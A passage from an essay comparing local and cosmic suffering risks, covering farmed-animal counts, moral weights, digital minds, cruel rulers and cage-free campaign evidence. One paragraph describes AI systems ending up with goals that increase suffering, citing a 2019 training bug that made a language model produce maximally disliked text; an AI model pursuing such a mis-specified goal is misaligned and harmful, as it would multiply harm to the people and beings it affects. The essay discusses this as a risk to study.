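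| Rule | Present suffering | Local s-risk | Cosmic s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 10,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 | 10 million | 0 |
| Ignore chances below 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Count no catastrophe as worse than 10^13 victims | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Be risk-averse about one's own impact, with R(x) = x^1.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

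Two of these rules rank local s-risks first, and two others rank present suffering first. A donor who rejects the cosmic wager because its chance of success is too small therefore needs a reason to accept a chance of 1 in 100 million. Someone who just dislikes small chances of success should probably help those who are suffering now.

The case for prioritising local s-risks is stronger if we judge a programme instead of a single gift. Ten thousand such gifts, or $10 billion, would remove a tenth of the local risk, giving a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The same sum spent on cosmic research would have only a 1 in 100 million chance of success. If we ignore chances below one in a million, we would exclude the cosmic research and put the local s-risk first, with 10^11 expected victims spared, compared with 10^8 for present suffering.

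But it's unclear which of these chances should count. Beckstead and Thomas object that when a rule ignores small probabilities, its result depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. A local catastrophe could happen in billions of slightly different ways, each too unlikely to count by itself. They suggest a version that uses the chance of an outcome at least as extreme as a given one, which fixes this problem but leaves the threshold arbitrary.

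The limit of 10^13 victims favours local s-risks only if we apply it to what each project prevents. If we apply it to all past suffering, the number of wild animals that have suffered has probably exceeded it already, and none of the three projects would do any good.

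## How large the suffering within our reach is and could become

The examples so far have used round numbers, such as ten billion victims for a present wrong and 10^15 for a future catastrophe on Earth. We can replace the first number with real counts. For the second we have only scenarios, but we can check them against the energy and computing power available on one planet.

### Farmed animals today

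Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

Fish and crustaceans are harder to count because the FAO records their weight rather than their number. The Fishcount project converts these weights into estimates of how many animals people kill. The table combines its estimates with those of the research organisation Rethink Priorities and of *The scale of animal agriculture*, a set of calculations based on several sources.

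| Group | Slaughtered per year | Alive at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 88 billion | about 29 billion |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion (86 to 181 billion) | 103 billion or 223 billion, depending on the source |
| Farmed crustaceans | 630 billion (310 to 950 billion) | 230 billion (150 to 370 billion), shrimp only |
| Black soldier fly larvae and mealworms | 472 billion (51 billion to 2.6 trillion) | 38 billion (4 to 255 billion) |

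The last column is the better guide to the amount of suffering because it reflects how long the animals live. Farms kill over three times as many insects as fish, but the larvae live for only a few weeks. About six farmed fish are alive at any moment for every farmed insect, according to Rethink Priorities' figures. The number of living fish is uncertain by a factor of two. Rethink Priorities used typical values in place of missing lifespan or mortality data for 92% of farmed species, which make up 22% of production by volume.

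These counts leave out many deaths. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes that the slaughter figures for land animals exclude animals that die earlier from disease or accidents. Fishcount's figures exclude deaths during rearing. Rethink Priorities' *Pre-slaughter mortality of farmed shrimp* reports that a large percentage of farmed shrimp die before they are old enough for slaughter. People also catch roughly one to two trillion wild fish a year.

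To know how badly the animals fare, we need research on each species as well as counts, and little exists for the most numerous ones. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or die in ice slurry without being stunned first. Insect farms kill their animals by freezing, baking, shredding, boiling or suffocating them, according to Vox's *Why Insect Farming Startups Are Going Bankrupt* (2026). It is unclear whether insects feel any of this, but Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who leads a project on animal sentience at the London School of Economics, told Vox that evidence for some form of sentience in insects is building. Rethink Priorities considers the chance that insects and shrimp are sentient too high to neglect, but says we know very little about what they experience on farms.

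### Two sets of moral weights

To add up the suffering of chickens, shrimp and people, we need moral weights, such as Rethink Priorities' "welfare ranges". An animal's welfare range is the gap between the best and worst it can feel, relative to the same gap in humans and adjusted for the chance that the animal feels anything at all. The figures are about 0.33 for a chicken, 0.09 for a fish, 0.03 for a shrimp and 0.002 for a silkworm, which can stand in for other insect larvae. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare range estimates* describes these figures as placeholders, but also as the best available.

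The other set weights animals by their number of neurons. A human has about 86 billion and a chicken 220 million, so a human counts for 390 chickens. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports a calculation by MacAskill on this basis, in which humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by 30 to 1.

The table converts the animals alive at any time into the number of humans with the same total weight. It leaves out insects.

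| Group | Alive at any time | Human equivalents by welfare range | Human equivalents by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 24 billion | 7.9 billion | 61 million |
| All farmed animals | 377 billion | 28 billion | 270 million |
| Humans | 8.1 billion | 8.1 billion | 8.1 billion |

Farmed animals therefore count for three and a half times as much as humanity under the first set of weights and a thirtieth as much under the second, about a hundredfold difference. The neuron total may leave out shrimp, but shrimp have so few neurons that including them would hardly change it.

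*Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* argues against the second set. Many neurons control movement or process images, so it is hard to see why having more neurons should make pain worse. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but few people would conclude that its pain matters three times as much.

The welfare ranges have problems too. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* shows that we can closely approximate them by multiplying the share of 90 behavioural signs that a species shows by the probability that it is sentient. An animal with 45% of the signs and an 80% chance of sentience would get a weight of about 0.36. But the method scores each sign as present or absent, although many come in degrees. An animal that learns in a very simple way can get the same credit as one that learns as we do, which probably makes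 some of the weights too high.

I would not trust either set to within a factor of ten. But giving them equal credence and averaging the totals yields about 14 billion human equivalents, which is still more than the human population. We can treat farmed animals as a minor problem only if we are nearly sure that something like the neuron count is right.

Both totals measure how much the animals could feel, not how much they suffer. If half of a farmed fish's life is neutral, multiplying its welfare range by its time alive overstates its suffering. One reader of *The scale of animal agriculture* made rough estimates of actual welfare, in which farmed chickens in total suffer 1.74 times as much as all humans are happy, farmed fish 1.52 times and farmed shrimp 1.05 times. These estimates depend on further guesses about how bad farm life is.

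### Very small animals and wild ones

Fish and shrimp farms feed their young on newly hatched brine shrimp, which weigh a few millionths of a gram. *The scale of animal agriculture* estimates that 540 trillion of them die each year and guesses a moral weight of 0.0002 for each. Weighted this way, they make up more than half of all farmed animal deaths but only about 1% of the farmed animals alive at any time, because each is probably sentient for only a day or so, if at all. The essay leans toward ignoring them altogether, perhaps no matter how many there are.

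Wild animals raise the same problem on a much larger scale. About 10^21 nematodes, or roundworms, live on Earth. If each had the moral weight guessed for a newly hatched brine shrimp, their total weight would be seven million times that of all farmed animals. Nematodes would also outweigh humanity if we weighted animals by neuron count. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, and if every nematode had that many, their total would be more than 400 times humanity's. Rethink Priorities has put the chance that nematodes are sentient at between 0.4% and 7%, and multiplying their total weight by that chance would not make it negligible.

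The total suffering of wild animals depends almost entirely on how much weight we decide to give the smallest ones, and more accurate counts won't settle that. We also don't know whether a typical nematode's life, if it feels like anything, is bad. The case for helping larger wild animals is easier to assess. Disease, hunger and predators clearly hurt mammals and birds, and people can already vaccinate some of them or limit their numbers with contraception. But for now, the clearest large-scale suffering within our reach is that of farmed animals, because people cause it directly and can stop.

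### Three ways a local s-risk could arise

The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts s-risks by cause. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something people or machines do for another purpose. An agential s-risk involves suffering that someone causes deliberately. A natural s-risk happens without anyone's involvement. Most discussion of these types concerns whole galaxies, but each could also occur on one planet.

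Natural suffering on Earth is that of wild animals, and it has gone on for hundreds of millions of years. It is unlikely to get worse suddenly, so the main question is whether it will continue. Future people might not intervene because they don't care, value untouched nature, or fear making things worse. Better forecasting would reduce that fear. If people care little about wild animals partly because they can't do much for them, they might care more as they become more able to help.

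### More fish, shrimp and insects

Factory farming is the obvious example of an incidental catastrophe, since farmers want cheap food and the suffering is a by-product. Rethink Priorities forecasts how many of the most numerous farmed animals will be alive at any one time in 2033. The last column of the table shows the increase multiplied by the welfare ranges above.

| Group | Recent number | Forecast for 2033 | Increase in human equivalents |
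|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 10 billion | 12 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Fish | 223 billion | 259 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Shrimp | 230 billion | 399 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Insects | 38 billion | 417 billion | 0.8 billion |

Insects make up about two-thirds of the additional animals but only 8% of the weighted increase. Fish and shrimp account for most of the rest of that increase. If these weights are roughly right, the growth of insect farming is less worrying than the growth of shrimp farming, which gets far less press. If an insect counted as much as a shrimp, insects would account for the largest share of the weighted increase.

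The insect forecast is also the least certain. It has a 90% range of 112 billion to 1.7 trillion insects alive at any time, and Rethink Priorities expects the lower end if most insect farms fail to make a profit. Vox reports that almost a quarter of the 20 or so largest startups, which had received almost half of all investment in the industry, have closed. The largest, Ÿnsect, ran out of money in late 2025 after raising over $600 million. A plant in Nebraska that would have killed about 300 billion larvae a year is on hold indefinitely. In December 2026 a French court placed the mealworm company Invers in receivership, according to Boursorama's *La start-up Invers, spécialisée dans les vers de farine, en redressement judiciaire* (2026).

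The main reason is cost. One analysis that Vox cites found that a tonne of insect meal costs about 10 times as much as soybean meal and 3.5 times as much as fishmeal. *Have the environmental benefits of insect farming been overstated?* describes a detailed model of Dutch production that puts the price at €5,116 per tonne, compared with about €1,296 for fishmeal, and better production methods alone would not close the gap. Insects need warmth and mostly eat by-products that farmers already feed to livestock. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Insect protein*, still sees possible growth in feed for farm animals, pets and fish, and cheaper energy or a move to warmer countries could help. But I now expect the number of farmed insects in 2033 to be near the bottom of the forecast range or below it.

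The forecasts for fish and shrimp don't depend on these companies. Between 1990 and 2019, the number of farmed fish killed each year grew ninefold, according to Fishcount. The best reason to doubt further rapid growth is the forecast for fish, which is only 16% growth over about a decade.

If the forecast is right, the problem will be about a third larger in total by 2033. That is a lot of additional suffering, but far too little to count as a local s-risk. Even if the total kept growing by a third every decade, it would take about 80 years to grow tenfold.

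### Digital minds

Artificial minds could multiply much faster than animals, because anyone with the hardware can copy software. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the danger to slavery. Most slaveholders wanted labour, and allowed suffering because they gave their victims little moral consideration. Future owners might treat digital workers the same way. Scientists might also run detailed simulations of societies or evolution and leave the suffering in because removing it would take effort or make the results less accurate.

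Saad is unusual in having published probabilities. In 2023, he gave a 60% chance that simulations containing at least tens of thousands of conscious minds will become feasible, assuming that nothing halts technological progress over the next century. If they do, he gave a 25% chance that people won't run them on a large scale. That leaves a 45% chance overall that people will run at least thousands of these simulations, containing tens of millions of minds. He also gave a 40% chance that, if such simulations are feasible, people would run them on a large scale without believing that the minds were conscious, which comes to 24% overall.

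These are one philosopher's estimates, and they concern consciousness, not suffering. They are lower than the 90% median in the 2025 expert survey partly because the survey figure was only for whether conscious computers are possible in principle. Such computers could be possible but still too difficult to build, or not worth building.

The strongest reason for doubt is that digital computers may be incapable of consciousness. Saad himself thinks it unclear whether any existing computer technology could support it. The philosopher David Pearce argues that a computer's separate bits can't join into a single unified experience. Vinding, in *Does digital or “traditional” sentience dominate in expectation?*, replies that artificial minds need not be digital. People might build them from lab-grown brain tissue, or from hardware that works more like neurons. The risk would remain, but it would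 be somewhat less alarming than with digital minds, because nobody can copy brain tissue a billion times overnight.

Even conscious software might not suffer. If useful minds that feel little or no pain are easy to design, most developers would probably build them once they believed the software was conscious. An s-risk of this kind would arise only if such minds were hard or expensive to build, or if the people in charge did not know or care that they were needed.

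### How many digital minds could Earth run?

We can estimate an upper limit from the electricity supply. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average. Suppose that a tenth of this powers minds that each work at the speed of a human brain, count as much as a human, and suffer as much, relative to what they can feel, as farmed animals do. We follow Bostrom in assuming that each mind needs 10^17 operations per second.

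Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at Bostrom's figure it performs 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 5,000 times as many. The table shows how many minds could run at once on hardware of different efficiency and compares those numbers with the two totals for farmed animals.

| Hardware | Minds running at once | Compared with farmed animals, by welfare range | Compared with farmed animals, by neurons |
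|---|---|---|---|
| Like current AI chips | 3.5 million | 1/8,000 | 1/77 |
| As efficient as a brain | 17.5 billion | 0.6 times | 65 times |
| 100 times as efficient as a brain | 1.75 trillion | 63 times | 6,500 times |

With today's chips, then, even a tenth of the world's electricity could not produce suffering on the scale of farming. Bostrom's figure for the brain may be too high, but if 10^15 operations per second are enough, the first row rises only to 350 million minds. That is slightly more than the neuron total for farmed animals but only about 1% of the other total. Suffering in digital minds could far exceed present animal suffering under both sets of weights only if hardware became more efficient than the brain or much more electricity went to running digital minds.

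A catastrophe with 10^15 human-like victims, the figure in earlier examples, is physically possible on Earth. But even with hardware 100 times as efficient as a brain, running that many minds would take about 57 times as much electricity as the world now generates, or roughly 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. A civilization that could build this much might also be able to leave Earth, in which case the risk might not stay local.

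Lower estimates of the number of victims weaken the case for preventing local s-risks in two ways. First, a 0.1% chance of 1.75 trillion victims amounts to 1.75 billion in expectation, which is less than the 28 billion human equivalents on farms now if we use welfare ranges, though more than the 270 million if we use neuron counts. Second, if the local stake is 1.75 trillion instead of 10^15, the cosmic stake is almost 600 times larger by comparison, so our chance of influencing the cosmic future must be smaller by the same factor for the local problem to come first.

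The limit could still be too low. Simple minds might need far less computing power than a brain yet suffer nearly as much. Artificial suffering might also be much more intense than an animal's, or last for centuries. But each of these is an additional assumption, and anyone who relies on one to argue that digital minds are the top local priority should say which.

### Cruel and indifferent rulers

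An agential catastrophe can happen only if someone wants others to suffer and has the power to make them suffer. Few people want this, but those who do may be unusually likely to gain power. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research showing that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulating people. Many ordinary people also believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and a dictator could use harsh punishment both to satisfy them and to display power. If advanced AI kept the dictator's regime in place, the suffering could continue indefinitely.

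AI systems might also end up with the goal of causing suffering. Most goals a badly trained system could end up with have nothing to do with suffering. But a system whose training almost succeeds will have goals that concern suffering, and a small error could make it increase suffering instead of reducing it. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people disliked, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. The consequences were trivial, but they would be serious if the same kind of error occurred in a system that controlled a country.

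No one seems to have published a probability for lasting rule by a sadist. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) lists sadism and vengefulness in powerful people as risk factors, alongside narrow moral concern, fanaticism and escalating conflict. He suggests that these factors make each other worse, so the worst outcomes probably need several at once. If so, multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk.

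The best reason for doubt is that such a regime would have to last, and even if machines protected it, its ruler would have to prefer cruelty to the many other uses of unlimited power.

The size of the human population also limits the harm. A tyrant who ruled everyone on Earth and tortured 1% of ten billion people would have 100 million victims at a time. That is less than 1% of the farmed-animal total if animals are weighted by welfare range, and about a third if they are weighted by neuron count, though torture is presumably far worse than most of what animals endure on farms. To cause far more suffering than that, a cruel ruler would need to create new victims, and the limits on digital minds would apply again.

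Indifferent rulers may be a greater danger than malicious ones because indifference is more common. Many leaders today pay little attention to animals. A government that made its own power permanent while caring only about its citizens might keep factory farms running for centuries, or let companies create digital workers without asking whether they suffer. Much of the harm would be incidental, but the government's permanent power would make it much harder for later reformers to stop.

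### Will better technology and good intentions prevent this?

Baumann describes two common reasons for optimism. Technology makes it easier to get what we want without causing suffering, and many people try to do good while very few want to do harm. By many measures, the world has long been improving. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that people have gradually extended moral concern to more beings, and that cultivated meat, grown from cells, may eliminate the demand for animal products.

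The main counterargument is factory farming. The number of land animals slaughtered each year rose from at least 10 billion around 1970 to 88 billion in 2024, while the human population slightly more than doubled. Technology made this growth possible during decades when human health and wealth improved enormously. Hardly anyone involved wanted animals to suffer. Baumann calls the rise of factory farming a possible blueprint for catastrophes involving artificial minds. I think it is a better guide to that risk than the improvement in human lives, because the potential victims, like farmed animals, would have no vote and little ability to object.

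Insect farms failed because their product cost too much, and concern for insects had little to do with it. This gives some hope that prices can reduce suffering even where moral concern doesn't. If cultivated meat or plant proteins become cheaper than chicken, people who don't care about chickens will still stop eating them. Baumann thinks it quite possible, but far from certain, that cultivated meat will make factory farming obsolete within a century. Prices may not help digital minds in the same way, because the cheapest design could be one that suffers.

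Even if factory farming will end anyway, a campaign could make it end sooner, as with the cage ban. At today's numbers and Rethink Priorities' weights, ending it in 2090 instead of 2100 would spare animals about 280 billion human-equivalent years of farming.

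## What has worked against large-scale suffering, and which work serves both aims

The case for local work assumes that people can reduce local suffering. We can check this for farmed animals, because campaigners have spent more than a decade trying to get hens out of cages.

### Pledges, laws and hens

A caged hen may have less floor space than a sheet of paper. Over 2,750 companies have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). By July 2025, companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a network of campaign groups, and it covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

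This rate counts companies, not hens. A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* pointed out that the rate overstates progress if the companies that buy the most eggs are the least likely to comply. If nine small hotel chains keep their commitments and one huge supermarket chain doesn't, the rate is 90%, but most of the hens may still be in cages.

Many cage-free egg pledges came due at the end of 2025, with mixed results so far. Hershey and Campbell's now use only cage-free eggs in the United States, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed the deadline and removed their policies (Ohlemeier 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*). The grocery chain Kroger also missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

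The gap is widest in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, lists ten international companies that had not confirmed by early November 2026 that they had met their 2025 pledges there. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but only 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023, its latest figure. It has said it will end its global commitment. Food Manufacture's *Unilever’s global cage-free egg U-turn* (2026) cites campaigners' estimate that the gaps in Unilever's supply leave 4.9 million hens in cages each year. The hotel company IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels meet its pledge, but none of its hotels in Greater China do. Companies blame a shortage of supply, but Hilton reports 100% cage-free eggs at the hotels it manages in the Philippines and over 95% in Malaysia and Thailand.

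Counts of hens are a better test than counts of companies. US farms had 148.8 million cage-free hens on 1 July 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) gives a total of 312 million hens laying eggs for people to eat, so about 48% were cage-free, up from 5.7% at the start of 2016.

That is a very large change, but smaller than companies promised. In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, Saulius Šimčikas (2019) calculated that the US would need 210 to 270 million cage-free hens by 2026 to meet every pledge. It has 55% to 71% of that number. The 31 egg producers in a survey he cites were more realistic, predicting on average that 43% of US eggs would be cage-free in 2025. That August, 45.7% of US hens were cage-free.

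Laws have also helped. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. Ten US states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Laws bind companies that never made a pledge, but politicians can suspend or delay them. Nevada suspended its rules for 120 days in February 2025, when bird flu had made eggs expensive. Campaigners are still waiting for the European Commission to propose new cage rules, and Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering* urges it to do so by the end of 2026.

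Campaigns for broilers, chickens raised for meat, have had less success. Campaigners ask companies to switch to slower-growing breeds, which makes the meat more expensive. THL UK, a British campaign group, reports that a group of food companies is withdrawing from this commitment, and acknowledges that progress on breeds had already been minimal. In 2019 Šimčikas expected that, without continued pressure from campaigners, companies would keep about a quarter of their broiler promises, with a range from 1% to 94%.

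### Animals helped per dollar

Šimčikas's estimate of 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar covers all charities' campaigns from 2005 to 2018. It starts from the number of hens used by companies that made pledges and subtracts those that would have been cage-free anyway, which leaves 240 to 390 million hens a year. It then multiplies this by the share of pledges that companies will keep (48% to 84% for hens) and the number of years the change will last, adds a similar figure for broilers, and divides the total by the cost of the campaigns.

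The number of years is among the least certain inputs, and Šimčikas's range of 4 to 36 years could by itself change the answer ninefold. The estimate leaves out volunteers' time, the future cost of making companies comply, and indirect effects on wild animals or public opinion. Šimčikas found that even under very pessimistic assumptions, the campaigns affected more than one chicken-year per dollar.

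Other estimates count different things. Šimčikas later made a more detailed estimate, which is unpublished but described in his comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* divides past averages by five to estimate what an extra dollar would do now. *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* covers five programmes, including a campaign to ban fur farming. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory* reviews a single charity. The Humane League, a campaign group, gives the lowest figure in an assessment of its own work, *Cost-effectiveness of THL’s corporate cage-free campaigns*.

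| Estimate | What it covers | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Šimčikas, 2019 | Hens and broilers, 2005–2018 | 9 to 120 chicken-years |
| Šimčikas's later estimate | Chicken welfare reforms, 2019–2020 | 65 chicken-years |
| *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* | Extra spending on campaigns | 10.8 years for hens, 3 for broilers |
| *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* | Five programmes in Poland | 136 animals, or 32 animal-years |
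| Animal Charity Evaluators | Animal Welfare Observatory | 8 hens or 48 broilers |
| The Humane League | Its own cage-free campaigns, 2015–2024 | 2 hens |

The Humane League's figure is low partly because it leaves out the number of years a reform lasts. If each of its two hens represents a place in a flock that stays cage-free for 4 to 36 years, the result is 8 to 72 hen-years per dollar, which is in line with the other figures. But the group has not published its calculations, because it fears people would misread them.

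An extra dollar probably does less good today than it did ten years ago, since the most willing companies have already changed. Šimčikas's later estimate implies that reforms were about 2.5 times as cost-effective in 2016–2018 as in 2019–2020, and The Humane League says getting companies to keep their promises is becoming harder in some regions.

At a cautious estimate of 10.8 hen-years per dollar, the $4,000 that saves a child's life through bednets would pay for about 43,000 hen-years outside cages. If leaving the cage improves a hen's life by a tenth of her welfare range, this is worth about 1,400 human-equivalent years with Rethink Priorities' weights and about 11 with neuron counts. The child might live another 70 years, worth at most 70 on the same scale. So the cage-free campaign is at least 20 times as good as the bednets with Rethink Priorities' weights, but may be only a sixth as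 good with neuron counts.

### Would it have happened anyway?

All these estimates assume that campaigns caused the change. Faunalytics warns that a rise in pledges doesn't prove this, because new laws could also explain it. Šimčikas thought that 18% to 26% of US eggs would have been cage-free without corporate campaigns. If that is still right, the campaigns account for roughly 70 to 90 million of today's cage-free hens. But his estimate allowed for laws in only four states, so the campaigns may account for fewer hens than this.

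The Humane League goes further, saying that hens have almost no chance of leaving their cages without advocates. There is some evidence for this in a March 2015 report from a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills. The report largely favoured enriched cages over cage-free barns, so the industry was not obviously about to abandon cages on its own. Public disapproval alone doesn't seem to be enough. The Humane League reports that 85% of US adults find caging hens unacceptable, yet about half of the country's hens are still in cages.

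The abolition of slavery is the best-studied case of a society ending a vast wrong it profited from. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery largely because the sugar colonies were in economic decline. If so, the campaigners mostly hastened an end that was already coming. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) challenged this by showing that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Abolition was also expensive. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in the 1830s, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years.

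In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown writes that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. He thinks the abolition movement of the 1780s owed a lot to the crisis of the American Revolution, and might not have arisen when it did, or in the same form, without it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill draws on this research to argue that abolition was far from inevitable.

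This history is evidence that moral progress can depend on deliberate effort, but we can't rerun it to see how much. We also can't treat each country that abolished slavery as a separate test, because Britain pressed others to follow. Brazil, for example, ended its slave imports in 1850 under pressure from the British navy. If Britain had not acted, abolition might have come decades later in many places, or not at all.

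Farmed animals and digital minds also lack enslaved people's ability to speak out and revolt against their treatment. Olaudah Equiano wrote a bestselling account of his enslavement, and a large revolt in Jamaica helped persuade Parliament to end slavery in the colonies in 1833. Because animals can't do this, progress for them is less likely without campaigners, but the campaigners' job is also harder. The British campaign had taken 46 years by 1833, so ten years of cage-free pledges is too short a record to show whether factory farming will end.

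### When the harm hasn't happened yet

We can count hens outside cages, but we can't count dictatorships that never arose or digital minds that were spared suffering, so people working on future s-risks need something else to measure. Ajantaival suggests using proxies, which are conditions that make very bad outcomes more or less likely. They include how far people extend their moral concern, how well rival groups cooperate, and whether society has safeguards against leaders with sadistic or vengeful tendencies. He thinks a good proxy is easier to measure than s-risk itself, motivates people, and appeals to those with other goals.

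Ajantaival compares this to medicine, where a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. But doctors have records of which habits preceded illness in millions of people, whereas nobody has observed an s-risk. Cruel leaders have caused suffering on the scale of a country, which is fair evidence for safeguards against them. We can't tell from this history which safeguards would hold against a ruler with advanced AI, and Ajantaival's list includes little about what they would be.

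We have even less evidence for digital minds. We could count the laws and company policies that protect them, but we couldn't tell whether these prevented any suffering until we knew which systems can suffer. Ajantaival warns against pursuing a proxy so hard that we lose sight of the real goal. The cage-free record shows how this might happen, since a group that measured its success in pledges would have counted Unilever's promise in full. Companies dropped their cage-free promises even though anyone can check whether a barn has cages. Promises about the inner lives of software are harder to check, so they would be much easier to abandon.

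When we can't measure how effective a project is, we can estimate how effective it would have to be to match an alternative. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that 1.75 trillion digital minds will suffer on Earth for ten years, each with half of a human's welfare range. The expected toll is about 8.8 billion human-equivalent years. On the assumptions above, $10 million spent on cage-free campaigns prevents the equivalent of about 3.6 million such years, using Rethink Priorities' weights. To match this, $10 million spent on rules for digital minds would have to reduce the risk by one part in 2,500. If we use neuron counts instead, a reduction of one part in about 300,000 would be enough.

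One part in 2,500 is not absurd for a problem that few people work on, especially if early rules shape later ones. But there is no record of similar projects to show whether it's realistic, and people who have chosen this work are likely to judge it generously.

### Five kinds of work

The table shows what these doubts about our cosmic influence mean for five kinds of work aimed at preventing vast suffering or loss.

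| Work | If our cosmic influence is large | If it is small | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | Top priority on the total view; could be harmful on strict suffering-focused views | Still saves people alive today | Forecasts and near misses |
| Preventing AI conflict | Among the best ways to prevent cosmic suffering | Useful only for conflicts on or near Earth | Almost none |
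| Widening moral concern | Could shape values that last | Helps animals now and perhaps digital minds later | Polls, laws and what people buy |
| Farmed-animal reform | Minor, unless it sets lasting precedents | The best-supported option | Counts of animals and costs |
| Rules for digital minds | Could govern vast numbers of minds in space | Valuable if Earth alone will hold many such minds | Rules adopted, but not suffering prevented |

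Preventing extinction does better in the third column than its usual defence suggests. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base the case on people who are alive now. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. Spread evenly, this is about 1.85% per decade, or more than 90 million expected deaths in the next ten years. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all.

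Suppose a $10 billion programme cuts this decade's risk by a hundredth, from 1.85% to about 1.83%. It would save about 925,000 lives in expectation, at around $11,000 each. US agencies often accept costs of around $10 million per life saved, so a government should clearly pay for it. A private donor who cares only about the near term could still save more lives with bednets. Anyone who uses Rethink Priorities' weights should also count the animal suffering on farms that a surviving humanity would keep running, at least until it reforms them.

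Work to prevent AI conflict loses the most value if our influence over the cosmic future is small, because most of the suffering it might prevent is far away. But its value also depends on why our influence is small. It may become more important if we have rivals in space, but if we live in a short simulation, both this work and rules for digital minds lose nearly all their value.

Work with both local and cosmic benefits is less sensitive to doubts about our cosmic influence than work with only cosmic benefits. Suppose our chance of having cosmic influence falls from 50% to 5%. A project whose expected value is entirely cosmic loses 90% of it. A project whose expected value was initially half local and half cosmic loses 45%, and one whose value is entirely local loses nothing.

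The shift would change some people's plans much more than others'. A researcher deciding between work on AI conflict and cage-free campaigns might choose differently. A government official working on pandemics has good reasons to continue either way. Someone who promotes concern for animals might keep the same job but choose different targets, such as a ban on cages that will help hens within five years instead of a declaration of principle that might influence settlers in space.

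### Work that might serve both aims

Vinding gives a reason to expect some overlap. Technology may keep advancing until it reaches physical limits, whoever controls it, while values and institutions could turn out in many ways. If so, improving values and institutions is a better way to influence the distant future than speeding up technology. This would also help on Earth. A society that took the suffering of unfamiliar minds seriously would treat shrimp and software better, and one that could remove a cruel leader would be safer whether or not it ever settled space.

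Local reforms might also set precedents. A cage ban establishes that a government can limit how companies treat beings that can't complain, and lawmakers could later extend such limits to protect digital minds. But we have no good evidence of how often one reform leads to another, and cage-free eggs might make people more comfortable with farming hens. Šimčikas leaves these indirect effects out of his estimate, but notes that they could matter more than the direct ones.

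Claims that the same work is best for both aims deserve suspicion. In a 2016 essay, *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines someone who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says that she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. It would be a remarkable coincidence if he were right, and he more likely started with the opera and looked for reasons afterwards. An animal advocate who concludes that cage-free campaigns are also the best way to protect the cosmic future should worry about having done the same, and so should an AI researcher who concludes that AI research is also the best way to help people and animals alive today.

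Suppose we rank 100 projects by how much they help on Earth and again by how much they help in the distant future. If the two rankings are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that the same project comes first in both. Shared causes, such as indifference to suffering, make a match more likely, but we should still usually expect a different project to come first in each ranking.

A project can be worth funding without being the best for either aim. If returns are constant, a donor who cares about both aims and splits a budget equally between the best local project and the best cosmic one achieves half of what the whole budget could have achieved on each. Spending it all on a single project that is 60% as good as the best on both aims would do better. A project that is 60% as good on the local aim but only 10% as good on the cosmic one would be a worse choice than putting 60% of the money into the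 best local project and 40% into the best cosmic one, which would achieve as much locally and four times as much for the distant future. The case for funding work on values and institutions therefore depends on how close it comes to the best specialised work on each aim, and nobody has a reliable estimate of this for the cosmic aim.

### AI safety and s-risks

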